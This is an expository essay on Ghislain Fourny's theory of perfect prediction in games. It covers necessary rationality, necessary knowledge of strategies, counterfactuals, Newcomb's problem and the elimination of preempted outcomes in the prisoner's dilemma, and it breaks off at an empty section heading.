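# Necessary Rationality and Perfect Prediction in Games: Why at Most One Outcome Survives

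## The basic ideas: games, deviations and possible worlds

When several people each make a choice, and the result depends on all their choices, which results could they all foresee and still bring about? The difficulty is that a person who foresees a bad result may choose differently and so prevent it.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on more than one person. Building on work by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny argued in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) that at most one outcome of a game is consistent with the players being rational, and knowing one another's choices, in every possible world. Most of the terms in this claim are standard and much older than the claim.

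### Games and payoffs

A game in normal form consists of a finite set $P$ of players, a set $\Sigma_i$ of strategies for each player $i$, and a payoff $u_i(\sigma)$ for each player at each strategy profile $\sigma$, which consists of one strategy chosen by each player. A profile determines everything that happens in the game, so "profile" and "outcome" are interchangeable. The players choose simultaneously, meaning that nobody learns another's choice before making their own, even if they choose on different days. They all know the rules and payoffs, play once, and cannot sign contracts. John Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described such players as acting independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

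The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, Row (she) and Column (he), each choose to cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yet Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does: 3 rather than 2 if Column cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column.

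Fourny treats payoffs as ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so replacing every 3 in the matrix with 1000 would not change the game. He also restricts players to pure strategies, so a player must pick a row or a column and may not toss a coin to decide. Most game theorists allow such coin tosses, which they call mixed strategies. Matching pennies, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), shows why. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose opponent can predict the choice will lose, so it makes sense to choose at random. Pure strategies suit ordinal payoffs, because comparing gambles requires averaging payoffs, and an average is meaningful only if the numbers record how much better one outcome is than another.

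Fourny also assumes that there are no ties, meaning that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, since each player's four payoffs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. A game in which two people each get 1 if they do the same thing and 0 otherwise does not. Fourny handles such games by adding a little noise to the payoffs.

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Without ties, this means it is better for every player. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome Pareto-dominates it. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, dominates mutual defection, which gives each player 1. It does not dominate the outcomes in which only one player defects, because the defector gets 3. So three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player gets 0. Pareto-optimality alone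 is therefore not a strong reason to favor an outcome.

### What a player could have got instead

Nash's way of testing an outcome is to change one player's strategy, leave everybody else's alone, and see whether that player gains. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy in the profile $\sigma$, and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others. Then $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

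$$u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}) \;\ge\; u_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

The same $\sigma_{-i}$ appears on both sides. In Nash's words, each player's strategy is the best available "if the strategies of the others are held fixed". Game theorists call a change in only one player's strategy a unilateral deviation. In the matrix, Row compares payoffs within a column, and Column compares payoffs within a row.

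Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because Row could switch to defection and get 3 instead of 2. An outcome where only one player defects is not an equilibrium either, because the other player gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. It is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal.

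Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides come up, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

A more cautious player might ask what she can count on no matter what the others do. For each of her strategies she looks up the worst payoff it could bring, and then she picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. What she secures in this way is her maximin payoff:

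$$m_i \;=\; \max_{s}\,\min_{t}\, u_i(s,t).$$

Here $s$ runs over player $i$'s own strategies, and $t$ over every combination of the other players' strategies. (Some writers call this payoff the minimax, often because they count losses rather than gains.) Row could get 0 if she cooperates but gets at least 1 if she defects, so her maximin payoff is 1, and so is Column's.

An outcome $\sigma$ is individually rational if $u_i(\sigma)\ge m_i$ for every player $i$. The outcomes in which only one player defects fail this test, because the player who cooperated gets 0 and could have guaranteed at least 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pass. Individual rationality has a long history in the study of repeated games, where it appears in the folk theorems.

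Every Nash equilibrium is individually rational. In an equilibrium, player $i$ cannot gain by switching to another strategy $\tau_i$ while the others keep theirs. Her payoff is therefore at least what $\tau_i$ would give her against the others' current strategies, and so at least the worst payoff $\tau_i$ can give her. This holds for every $\tau_i$, including the one that secures her maximin payoff. The converse is false, since mutual cooperation is individually rational but is not a Nash equilibrium. Fourny starts from individual rationality, the weaker condition.

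### Possible worlds and knowledge

Foreseeing an outcome involves knowledge, which game theorists usually model with possible worlds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* describes a possible world as a way that the world could have been. Let $\Omega$ be the set of worlds under consideration. In each world, every player makes one choice, so each world has exactly one outcome, though two worlds with the same outcome may differ in what the players know. An event is a set of worlds. For instance, "Row cooperates" is the set of worlds in which Row cooperates.

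In any given world $w$ a player can rule out some worlds and not others. Write $\Pi_i(w)$ for the set of worlds that player $i$ cannot rule out in $w$. She knows an event $E$ if it holds in all of them:

$$K_i(E)=\{\,w\in\Omega : \Pi_i(w)\subseteq E\,\}.$$

She never rules out the world she is actually in, so whatever she knows is true. Without that condition, the definition would describe belief, which can be mistaken.

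The prisoner's dilemma again gives a small example. Suppose there are four worlds, one for each cell, and each player knows their own choice but not the other's. The worlds that Row cannot rule out form a row of the matrix, and those that Column cannot rule out form a column. In the world where both cooperate, Row knows that she cooperates but not that Column does, because she cannot rule out the world in which he defects. She also knows that Column does not know her choice. This is a substantial piece of knowledge, which the modeller introduced by using only four worlds. To let Row suspect that Column has guessed her choice, the modeller has to add a fifth world in which both cooperate and Column knows what she has chosen. At the other extreme, a player who can rule out every world except the actual one knows the outcome.

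Players may also know things about one another's knowledge. Suppose that each student in a class arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). They all know it, but each may think that nobody else does. If one of them now says it aloud, then everybody knows that everybody knows, everybody knows *that*, and so on without end. The instructor's lateness has become common knowledge. Write $K^1(E)$ for the event that every player knows $E$, $K^2(E)$ for the event that every player knows $K^1(E)$, and so on upward. Common knowledge of $E$ is the event that all of these hold together:

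$$C(E)=\bigcap_{n\ge 1}K^n(E).$$

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave his own definition in 1976.

The extra layers of knowledge can change what people do. For example, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Both diners already knew that somebody was messy. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped immediately. At the second ring, they both wipe. Without the announcement, neither could have started reasoning this way, because neither could be sure the other knew that anyone was messy.

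Game theorists often assume common knowledge that the players are rational. This means that the players are rational in every world they cannot rule out, in every world they could not rule out if they were in one of those, and so on. The assumption leaves open how players behave in worlds that everybody has ruled out.

### Had she chosen otherwise

We need those remaining worlds to judge whether a choice was rational. To judge Row's choice, we compare what she got with what she would have got by choosing otherwise, but a player who knows her own choice has already ruled out every world in which she chooses otherwise.

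Statements about what would have happened, which philosophers call counterfactuals, differ from ordinary "if" sentences. In a well-known example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true because somebody killed him, but "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows.

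Lewis proposed ordering possible worlds by their distance from the actual one. "If $A$ had been the case, $B$ would have been the case" is then true in a world $w$ exactly when $B$ holds in the nearest world to $w$ in which $A$ holds. Fourny writes $f(w,A)$ for that nearest world, so the condition becomes $f(w,A) \in B$. More general versions allow several worlds to be equally near. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Boris Kment states the received view in that form, with $B$ required to hold in all the closest worlds in which $A$ holds.

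Philosophers usually understand the nearness of worlds as similarity, but worlds can be similar in many respects, and philosophers disagree about how to weigh them. Kment, for example, rejects Lewis's weights because of several counterexamples. Context seems to matter too. If Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, we could say that he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his weapons.

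The same latitude exists in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players in fact cooperate, we can ask what would have happened if Row had defected. In one possible world, Column still cooperates, as he actually did, and Row gets 3. In another, the players still choose alike, so Column defects too and Row gets 1. The payoff matrix doesn't determine which of these worlds is nearer to the actual one.

Fourny reads Nash equilibrium as assuming that in the nearest world where a player chooses differently, the others always choose just as they actually do. The right-hand side of Nash's inequality is then her payoff in that world. There is a good reason to assume this, since Row and Column sit in separate rooms and nothing Row does can affect Column's choice. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accordingly classed the acts of other players with "chance events, natural disasters and acts of God", as facts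 about which a player can only have beliefs.

But this is still an assumption. The argument for defecting whatever the other player does works only if each player believes that the other's choice does not depend on their own, a condition stated explicitly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory. If Row believes that Column will match her choice, it may be rational for her to cooperate. Column's choice would then depend counterfactually on hers, meaning that his would have been different if hers had been, whether or not one choice causes the other.

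Individual rationality does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Suppose that Row cooperates, knowing that Column will defect and that she will get 0. Had she defected, she would have got 3 or 1, depending on what Column does in the nearest world where she defects. Both are better than 0, so her choice was bad on either view.

### Procedures and assumptions

A solution concept is a rule that picks out a set of outcomes for each game, either as advice to the players or as a prediction of what they will do. Nash equilibrium and individual rationality are both solution concepts. Theorists often try to characterise the same concept both by a procedure that uses only the payoff matrix and by assumptions about how the players choose and what they know or believe.

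The best-known case concerns strict dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The procedure is to delete every strictly dominated strategy, then repeat this in the smaller game until no strictly dominated strategies remain. The matching assumptions are that the players are rational and that there is common belief in their rationality. Common belief is defined like common knowledge, but with full confidence in place of knowledge. Under these assumptions, players choose only strategies that survive the deletions, and they could play any profile of surviving strategies.

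The two descriptions correspond round by round. A rational player never plays a dominated strategy, whatever she believes about the others. If she also believes that they are rational, she gives no weight to their dominated strategies, and some of her own may then be dominated in the game that remains. Each further layer of belief justifies another round of elimination. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single round eliminates cooperation for both players and leaves only mutual defection.

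Someone who dislikes that result can dispute the assumptions behind it, including the belief that the other player's choice does not depend on one's own. Fourny disputes that belief. His solution concept also combines a procedure with a set of assumptions. The procedure deletes single outcomes rather than whole strategies, beginning with outcomes that are not individually rational. The assumptions are rationality and knowledge of strategies in every possible world.

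## What the two assumptions say

The first of Fourny's two assumptions, necessary rationality, is that every player is rational in every possible world, including those in which somebody chose differently. If $R$ is the set of worlds in which all the players are rational, the assumption is

$$R=\Omega.$$

A player is rational in a world $w$ if she could not have got more by choosing otherwise. For each alternative choice $A$, her payoff in $w$ must be at least her payoff in $f(w,A)$, the nearest world in which she does $A$ instead. Fourny also states the assumption as a counterfactual: if a player had picked a different strategy, all players would still have acted rationally.

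Necessary knowledge of strategies is the assumption that in every possible world, every player knows what all the players choose in that world. Write $[\sigma(w)]$ for the set of worlds that have the same outcome as $w$. Then

$$\Pi_i(w)\subseteq[\sigma(w)]\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every world } w.$$

Fourny requires $\Pi_i(w)=\{w\}$, which means that a player can rule out every world except the one she is in. This is equivalent to knowing the outcome if no two worlds share an outcome. Stated as a counterfactual, the assumption is that the players all know the outcome will be $\sigma$, and that if it had been $\tau$, they would all have known that instead.

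The assumptions restrict which worlds count as possible. "Every possible world" therefore leaves out some worlds we can imagine, such as one with a foolish player.

### Necessary rationality and common knowledge of rationality

Necessary rationality implies common knowledge of rationality. Suppose $R=\Omega$. Every world a player cannot rule out belongs to $\Omega$, and therefore to $R$. So in every world every player knows that everyone is rational, which means $K^1(R)=\Omega$. The same argument applied to $K^1(R)$ gives $K^2(R)=\Omega$, and so on for every further layer. Hence $C(R)=\Omega$.

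The converse fails, because rationality can be common knowledge without being necessary. An example is a prisoner's dilemma with four worlds, one for each cell, where both players know the outcome in every world and deviations are unilateral. Both players are rational only in the world where both defect, because that is the only Nash equilibrium. In that world they have ruled out the other three, so their rationality is common knowledge. But it is not necessary, because in each of the other three worlds at least one player is irrational.

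In one of those three worlds, Row cooperates and Column defects. Row's actual defection counts as rational because it gets her 1, and she would have got 0 in that world. But in that world she cooperates knowing that Column defects, which no rational player would do. Common knowledge of rationality places no condition on worlds that everybody has ruled out, so it allows the comparison, but necessary rationality does not allow it.

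### Knowing what the others do, and what they would have done

Under necessary knowledge of strategies, every player correctly predicts what every other player does, and would still have predicted correctly if the other had acted differently. Suppose Row writes to Column promising to cooperate, and then does. Column believes her letter and is right, but if she had changed her mind after posting it, he would still have believed it and been wrong. His knowledge therefore falls short of what the assumption requires. Suppose instead that Column has known Row for years and can tell how she thinks. He correctly predicts that she will cooperate, and if her thinking had led her to defect, he would have foreseen that too.

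The players still choose simultaneously, so Column has to work out for himself what Row does.

Necessary knowledge of strategies does not by itself make one player's *choice* depend on another's. In the four-world example, Column knows the outcome in every world, so his prediction varies with Row's choice, but he would have defected whatever she did. Whether he would also have acted differently depends on what is rational for him in the world where she chooses otherwise, so both assumptions are needed.

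### What actual knowledge and rationality give

The ordinary versions of the assumptions, which concern only the actual world, already imply that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows this for players who are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others choose. Each player's choice must then be the best available given the others' choices, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

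The players need no common knowledge for this, and they need not even know that the others are rational. In an example from the same paper, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if they choose $C$ and $c$, 1 if they choose $D$ and $d$, and 0 otherwise. In one state of the model they choose $D$ and $d$, and each knows the other's action. That is an equilibrium, though a poor one for both. Rowena meanwhile thinks there is an even chance that Colin is of a type that chooses irrationally. She is sure of his action, and that is enough. (More has to be known when players are uncertain about one another's actions and the equilibrium is in their beliefs. With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger then do require common knowledge, though only of the beliefs.)

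Nash's restriction to unilateral deviations is built into the definition of rationality. For Aumann and Brandenburger, a rational player maximizes her expected payoff given her beliefs about the others' actions, and those beliefs stay the same whichever action she considers taking.

Suppose we drop that restriction. Let $r(\tau_i)$ be what the others would have done if player $i$ had chosen $\tau_i$. Her choice in the outcome $\sigma$ is rational if, for every alternative $\tau_i$,

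$$u_i(\sigma)\;\ge\;u_i(\tau_i,r(\tau_i)).$$

If $r(\tau_i)$ is always $\sigma_{-i}$, this is Nash's inequality. If $r$ can be anything, $\sigma$ is easiest to justify when the others would have responded to each alternative in the way that is worst for player $i$. So $\sigma$ can be rational for her exactly when $u_i(\sigma)\ge\min_t u_i(\tau_i,t)$ for every $\tau_i$, that is, when $u_i(\sigma)\ge m_i$. With $r$ unrestricted, assuming that the players are rational and know what everyone chooses therefore yields only individual rationality.

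The two readings can give quite different results. In this game from Fourny, Row picks D, E or F, and Column picks A, B or C.

| | Column picks A | Column picks B | Column picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks D** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Row picks E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Row picks F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

If deviations are unilateral, the only possible outcome is F and C, which gives Row 5 and Column 6. Without that assumption, D and A (6, 8) and F and B (8, 5) are also possible, because all three outcomes give Row at least her maximin payoff of 5 and Column at least his of 3. At D and A, Row could have got 7 by playing F if Column would have stuck to A. But if he would have switched to C, F would have given her only 5, so she was right to play D.

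Giving up unilateral deviations makes the theory weaker, so something else has to narrow the outcomes down again. In Fourny's theory, the two necessary assumptions do this by requiring the response $r(\tau_i)$ to belong to a world in which all the players are still rational and still know the outcome.

### Dupuy and projected time

Fourny takes the assumptions from two philosophical papers that Dupuy published in 1992 and 2000. In them, Dupuy wrote of "essential" prediction and insisted on separating causal dependence from counterfactual dependence. For example, suppose two newspapers print the same agency's football results. If one had reported a different score, the other would have too, although neither influences the other. Fourny's own example is a pair of entangled particles in quantum physics. One can say that if a measurement on one particle had come out differently, the measurement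 on the other would have too, although there is no causal influence between them.

A prediction and the choice it concerns could be related in the same way. A choice today cannot cause yesterday's prediction of it, but it may still be true that if the choice had been different, the prediction would have been too.

Dupuy made this idea part of a theory of time. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he contrasts two conceptions of time. In "occurring time", the future branches like a decision tree, and the branches that nobody takes could still have happened. In "projected time", the future is fixed, and past and future determine each other in a loop. People act on the future they expect, and their actions produce it. Predicting in projected time means looking for a fixed point, an expectation that comes true once people have reacted to it.

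Traffic forecasts, which Dupuy mentions, illustrate this. Suppose that drivers avoid a busy road, so that when the radio predicts $x$ cars, $4{,}000-x$ turn up. If the radio predicts 3,000 cars, only 1,000 turn up. The forecast comes true only if it is 2,000. Dupuy's favorite case is postwar French economic planning, which he describes, following the economist Roger Guesnerie, as a search for a picture of the future attractive and credible enough that people would bring it about.

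Some predictions have no fixed point. If investors knew that a bubble would burst in June, they would sell now, and it would burst now. Dupuy was mainly interested in catastrophes, where the problem is acute because people who heed a forecast of disaster prevent the disaster. The problem also arises in games whenever a player who foresees an outcome would prevent it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of whether a prediction can depend on a choice is a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has done this thousands of times and has never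 been wrong.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **Agent takes both** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever is in the opaque one. But agents who take both leave with $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box leave with $1 million.

In all the decision theories that Fourny compares, the agent maximizes her expected payoff. The theories differ in which probabilities she uses. In causal decision theory, she uses the probability that the box *would be* full if she took one box, and the probability that it would be if she took both. Defenders of this theory hold that a free choice makes no difference to anything it cannot cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so both probabilities equal $p$, the probability that it is full. The expected payoff is then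 $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ for taking one box and $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$ for taking both, so taking both is better by 1,000 for every value of $p$.

Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities, which measure how likely the box is to be full given that she takes one box or both. If the predictor never errs, these are 1 and 0, so one box is worth a million and two are worth a thousand. One box can be better even if the predictor is far from perfect. If the predictor is right with probability $q$ whatever she chooses, one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and two are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)+1{,}000$, so one box is better whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5005.

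Like causal decision theory, Fourny's "non-Nashian" decision theory is based on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. But it assumes that the prediction would still have been correct. If the agent had taken both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen that, and the opaque box would have been empty.

| Theory | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
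|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $p$ | $p$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ | $1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000$ |
| Evidential | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-Nashian | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The disagreement stems from two notions of free choice. Under the strong notion, a choice is free only if everything it could not have caused would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. In a game, Row cannot cause Column's choice, so Column's choice stays fixed when Row deviates, which makes the deviation unilateral. Under the weak notion, which Fourny adopts, a choice is free if the agent could have chosen otherwise, even though the prediction would then have been different too.

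He also argues that the puzzle is underspecified, because the story leaves open what the prediction would have been if the agent had chosen otherwise. Others have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, represented the link between choice and prediction as a network of probabilities and found that the two recommendations assume different networks. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, treated the puzzle as a game in which the agent is unsure about the order of moves. She takes one box if her confidence in the predictor, measured by the probabilities she gives to the possible orders, is high enough, and otherwise takes both.

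If this view is right, the two sides disagree about the facts of the case, and neither is making a mistake about rationality. This is fair for Newcomb's problem, because whoever poses it can add whatever details they like. It is less helpful for a game between two real people, where there is presumably a fact about what Column would have done, and a theory that assumes otherwise will lead to bad advice.

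### Is it really a third theory?

In the later paper, Fourny insists that counterfactual dependence differs in kind from statistical dependence, because statistical dependence always runs both ways and counterfactual dependence need not. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) had equated the two and called counterfactual dependence symmetrical. Because of that earlier position and the identical last two rows of the table, readers may suspect that Fourny has just renamed evidential decision theory.

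In *Temps et rationalité* (1994), Dupuy also connected several kinds of supposedly irrational behavior, such as throwing good money after bad, with evidential choices in Newcomb problems where the choice and the result have a common cause. He found that in both, the agent gives herself power over the past and observes herself as if from outside.

The theories should disagree about one such problem, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of the gene, so evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, counts against it. Causal decision theory permits smoking, because a smoker who had abstained would still have had the gene. Fourny's theory should permit it too, since the dependence he describes holds between a choice and a prediction of it, and nobody here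 predicts the choice.

A second difference matters more for games. Evidential decision theory considers only worlds that the agent has not ruled out, and under perfect prediction she has ruled out all but one. If she is certain that she will take one box, then the probability that she takes both is 0, and a probability conditional on an event of probability 0 is ordinarily undefined because it requires dividing by 0. She therefore cannot ask how full the box is likely to be given that she takes both, though she can still ask what would have happened if she had. A theory in which all the players know the outcome needs counterfactuals, so Fourny's claim to a separate theory seems justified on this point.

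Fourny's theory is harder to distinguish from others that appeared after Dupuy's first papers and also let predictions depend on choices. In some of these, an agent decides as if she were determining the result of reasoning that the predictor has also carried out. If she had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too, just as two calculators given a different sum would both have shown a different answer. Fourny requires only that the prediction would still have been right, however the predictor manages it. In principle, this covers players who think in different ways. But he also appeals to shared reasoning from shared assumptions when he explains how players come to predict each other, so the difference may be small in practice.

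The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn came to accept dependent choices after long defending taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Dependency Equilibria*, he argues that mutual cooperation can be fully rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He suggests that the players' actions may appear to depend on each other only because they have a common cause, which he looks for in the players' states of mind when they decide. Spohn thus tries to explain the dependence causally, whereas Fourny assumes it.

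### Can separate choices depend on each other?

Most game theorists would object to that assumption. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim, for whom the choices of two agents in a non-cooperative game are "by definition independent events". On this view, Fourny has assumed the dependence between the players' choices rather than derived it from their rationality.

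The economists Dekel and Gul explain in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* how the mistake might arise. Two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma will surely do the same thing, since their situations are identical. This is a conclusion about how rational players behave, so when Row considers departing from that behavior, she has no right to assume that Column would depart with her. The mistake is to assume this anyway and conclude that the players must choose between both cooperating and both defecting, and so should cooperate. The economist Ken Binmore has made much the same complaint about the argument that twins who reason identically should cooperate.

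Dekel and Gul also apply this to Newcomb's problem. They would take both boxes, so a predictor who knows them well would correctly predict this and leave the opaque box empty. If they were to take only the opaque box, her prediction would be wrong and they would get nothing. They argue that assuming she would be right even then leads to a contradiction.

The supposition is consistent by itself. There could be just two worlds, one where the agent takes one box and the box is full, and one where she takes both and it is empty. The predictor is right in both. A contradiction appears only if the contents of the box must also stay the same when the agent's choice changes. That requirement is the strong notion of free choice, which is the point in dispute. So the objection doesn't refute Fourny's assumption, but it does show that the assumption has to come from something other than the players'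 rationality.

Frahm replies that independence itself conflicts with knowledge. If the players know each other's strategies, they will choose in a coordinated way, whereas independence makes sense if each has only beliefs about the other. He also asks why Row should treat Column's strategy as settled and her own as open when neither has decided. His argument is persuasive in a game like matching pennies, where a player who knew about a deviation would respond to it. It is less persuasive in the prisoner's dilemma if, as most game theorists think, Column would defect even knowing what Row was doing.

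Work on determinism gives some further support. Dorr points out in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that, in a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix how often you blink. If you had blinked once more a minute ago, either the distant past would have been different or the laws would not have held, although we naturally think that neither would have been the case. Dupuy approaches the same difficulty through an ancient puzzle. In his Stanford profile, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he says that the philosopher Diodorus Kronos showed three apparently self-evident claims to be incompatible: the past is fixed, the possible cannot lead to the impossible, and the future is open.

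So it is not obviously absurd to let the past vary with a present choice. But Fourny needs the much stronger claim that Column's prediction would vary with Row's choice. Even if something in the past would have been different had Row defected, it might have been only the position of a few atoms, and not Column's prediction.

Dekel and Gul discuss a paradox from Giacomo Bonanno that raises a separate difficulty bearing on necessary rationality. An agent can choose *a*, which pays 100 dollars, or *b*, which pays nothing. If she is rational, she does not choose *b*. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so it is true that if she chooses *b*, she gets at least 1,000 dollars. But then choosing *a* is irrational too, and she has no rational choice left. According to Dekel and Gul, the problem arises because the argument still assumes she is rational while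 she considers an irrational act.

Using counterfactuals avoids the problem, because in the nearest world where she chooses *b* she gets nothing. But necessary rationality brings the problem back, because if the agent is rational in every possible world, she never chooses *b* in any of them, so there is no nearest world to consider. Fourny deals with this by letting players reason about worlds that turn out to be impossible.

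### Predicting without simulating

Another objection is that it is unclear how the players could predict each other at all. If Row predicts Column by simulating his reasoning, she must also simulate his prediction of her reasoning, which includes her prediction of his, and so on. Neither player can hold a complete copy of the other's reasoning. Maitzen and Wilson find a regress in Newcomb's problem too, and conclude that nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

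The players can predict each other's choices without simulating each other. Similarly, two people who add the same column of figures each know what total the other gets without imagining the other's every step. Fourny and colleagues describe players who assume that the game has a solution that everybody knows. The players then discard each outcome that somebody would have prevented if they had foreseen it, since such an outcome can't be the solution. If one outcome remains, every player finds it and knows that the others have too.

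This resolves the regress, provided that the reasoning leaves exactly one outcome. If it left two, the players could not tell which one the others expected. Uniqueness therefore helps explain how the players can predict one another.

The reply has a gap, however. Players who accept unilateral deviations also deduce a unique answer in the prisoner's dilemma, that both defect, and they predict each other perfectly. Deduction explains how players can know what the others actually do. But Column deduces Row's choice from her rationality, so if she had made a mistake, his deduction would have been the same and his prediction wrong. To get knowledge in every possible world, one has to suppose that if Row had chosen differently, it would have been because correct reasoning led to a different answer, which Column would also have reached. It is hard to say what that means, since correct reasoning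 about a given game leads to only one answer.

### Is it enough to believe in perfect prediction?

Fourny suggests, following Dupuy, that the two assumptions need not be true. It is enough for the players to *believe* that, in all possible worlds, they are rational and predict one another, because people act on what they believe.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two believers both cooperate, as in Douglas Hofstadter's earlier theory of "superrationality", and each gets 2 as expected. Their belief about what would have happened otherwise may well be false. If Row had defected, Column might have noticed nothing and cooperated anyway. Neither finds out, because Row did not defect.

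This reasoning does not work for a believer who meets a non-believer. Suppose Row believes in perfect prediction and thinks Column does too, while Column reasons in the usual way. Row cooperates and gets 0, while Column defects and gets 3, an outcome that is not even individually rational. If the payoffs are money and a fraction $p$ of the people one meets cooperate, a believer earns $2p$ on average and a non-believer earns $3p+(1-p)=2p+1$. The non-believer always earns 1 more, just as someone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes always gets 1,000 dollars more if the choice makes no difference to the prediction.

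Holding the belief can benefit a player if other people know about it. Fourny and colleagues discuss a game in which Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he does not, both get 0. If he does, Mary can keep faith, which gives each of them 1, or betray him, which gives her 2 and him −1. Their theory is about games in which both players hold the belief, and it predicts that Peter will trust Mary and she will keep faith. The outcome may be different if only one of them holds it.

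If Peter alone believes, but thinks that Mary does too, he trusts her and she betrays him. If Mary alone believes, she won't betray Peter, because she thinks he would have foreseen it and refused to trust her. If Peter knows this about her, he will trust her, and each gets 1. If he thinks she is an ordinary player, he won't trust her, and she gains nothing from her belief.

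## Why at most one outcome survives when players choose simultaneously

Two players who accept both assumptions cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter derived this result from the game's symmetry, since players in identical positions who reason alike will choose alike. Fourny's argument doesn't need symmetry, which most games lack. Round by round, he removes outcomes that he calls preempted. An outcome is preempted if a player who foresaw it would have a choice that guarantees a higher payoff.

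### The prisoner's dilemma in steps

The prisoner's dilemma takes two rounds. The matrix shows when each outcome drops out.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 (survives) | 0, 3 (out in round 1) |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 (out in round 1) | 1, 1 (out in round 2) |

The first round removes the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. These outcomes are not individually rational, because the cooperator gets 0 and could have guaranteed at least 1 by defecting. A rational player who knows that the other will defect therefore does not cooperate. This round requires only the ordinary versions of the assumptions, namely that in the actual world the cooperator is rational and knows the outcome.

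Those versions alone eliminate neither remaining outcome, because whether Row is right to accept either one depends on what Column would have done if Row had chosen differently.

Round two eliminates mutual defection. Suppose that both players defect and Row knows it, so she gets 1. If she had cooperated instead, she would still have known the outcome, by necessary knowledge of strategies, and would still have been rational, by necessary rationality. Round one showed that no rational player cooperates knowing that the other will defect, so Column must have been cooperating too, and Row would have got 2. Since 2 is more than 1, it was irrational for her to defect. The ordinary versions of the assumptions could not eliminate mutual defection, because they do not cover the counterfactual case in which Row cooperates.

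The two assumptions together imply that Column would have cooperated if Row had, without a further assumption that he copies her.

Necessary rationality assumes that a player could not slip and choose irrationally. Someone who believes in unilateral deviations will reply that Column was going to defect anyway, so if Row had cooperated, she would have been irrational. This is not unreasonable, because if a rational player who was about to defect had cooperated, perhaps the most likely explanation is that she slipped, and then she would have got 0.

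### Why cooperating needs its own argument

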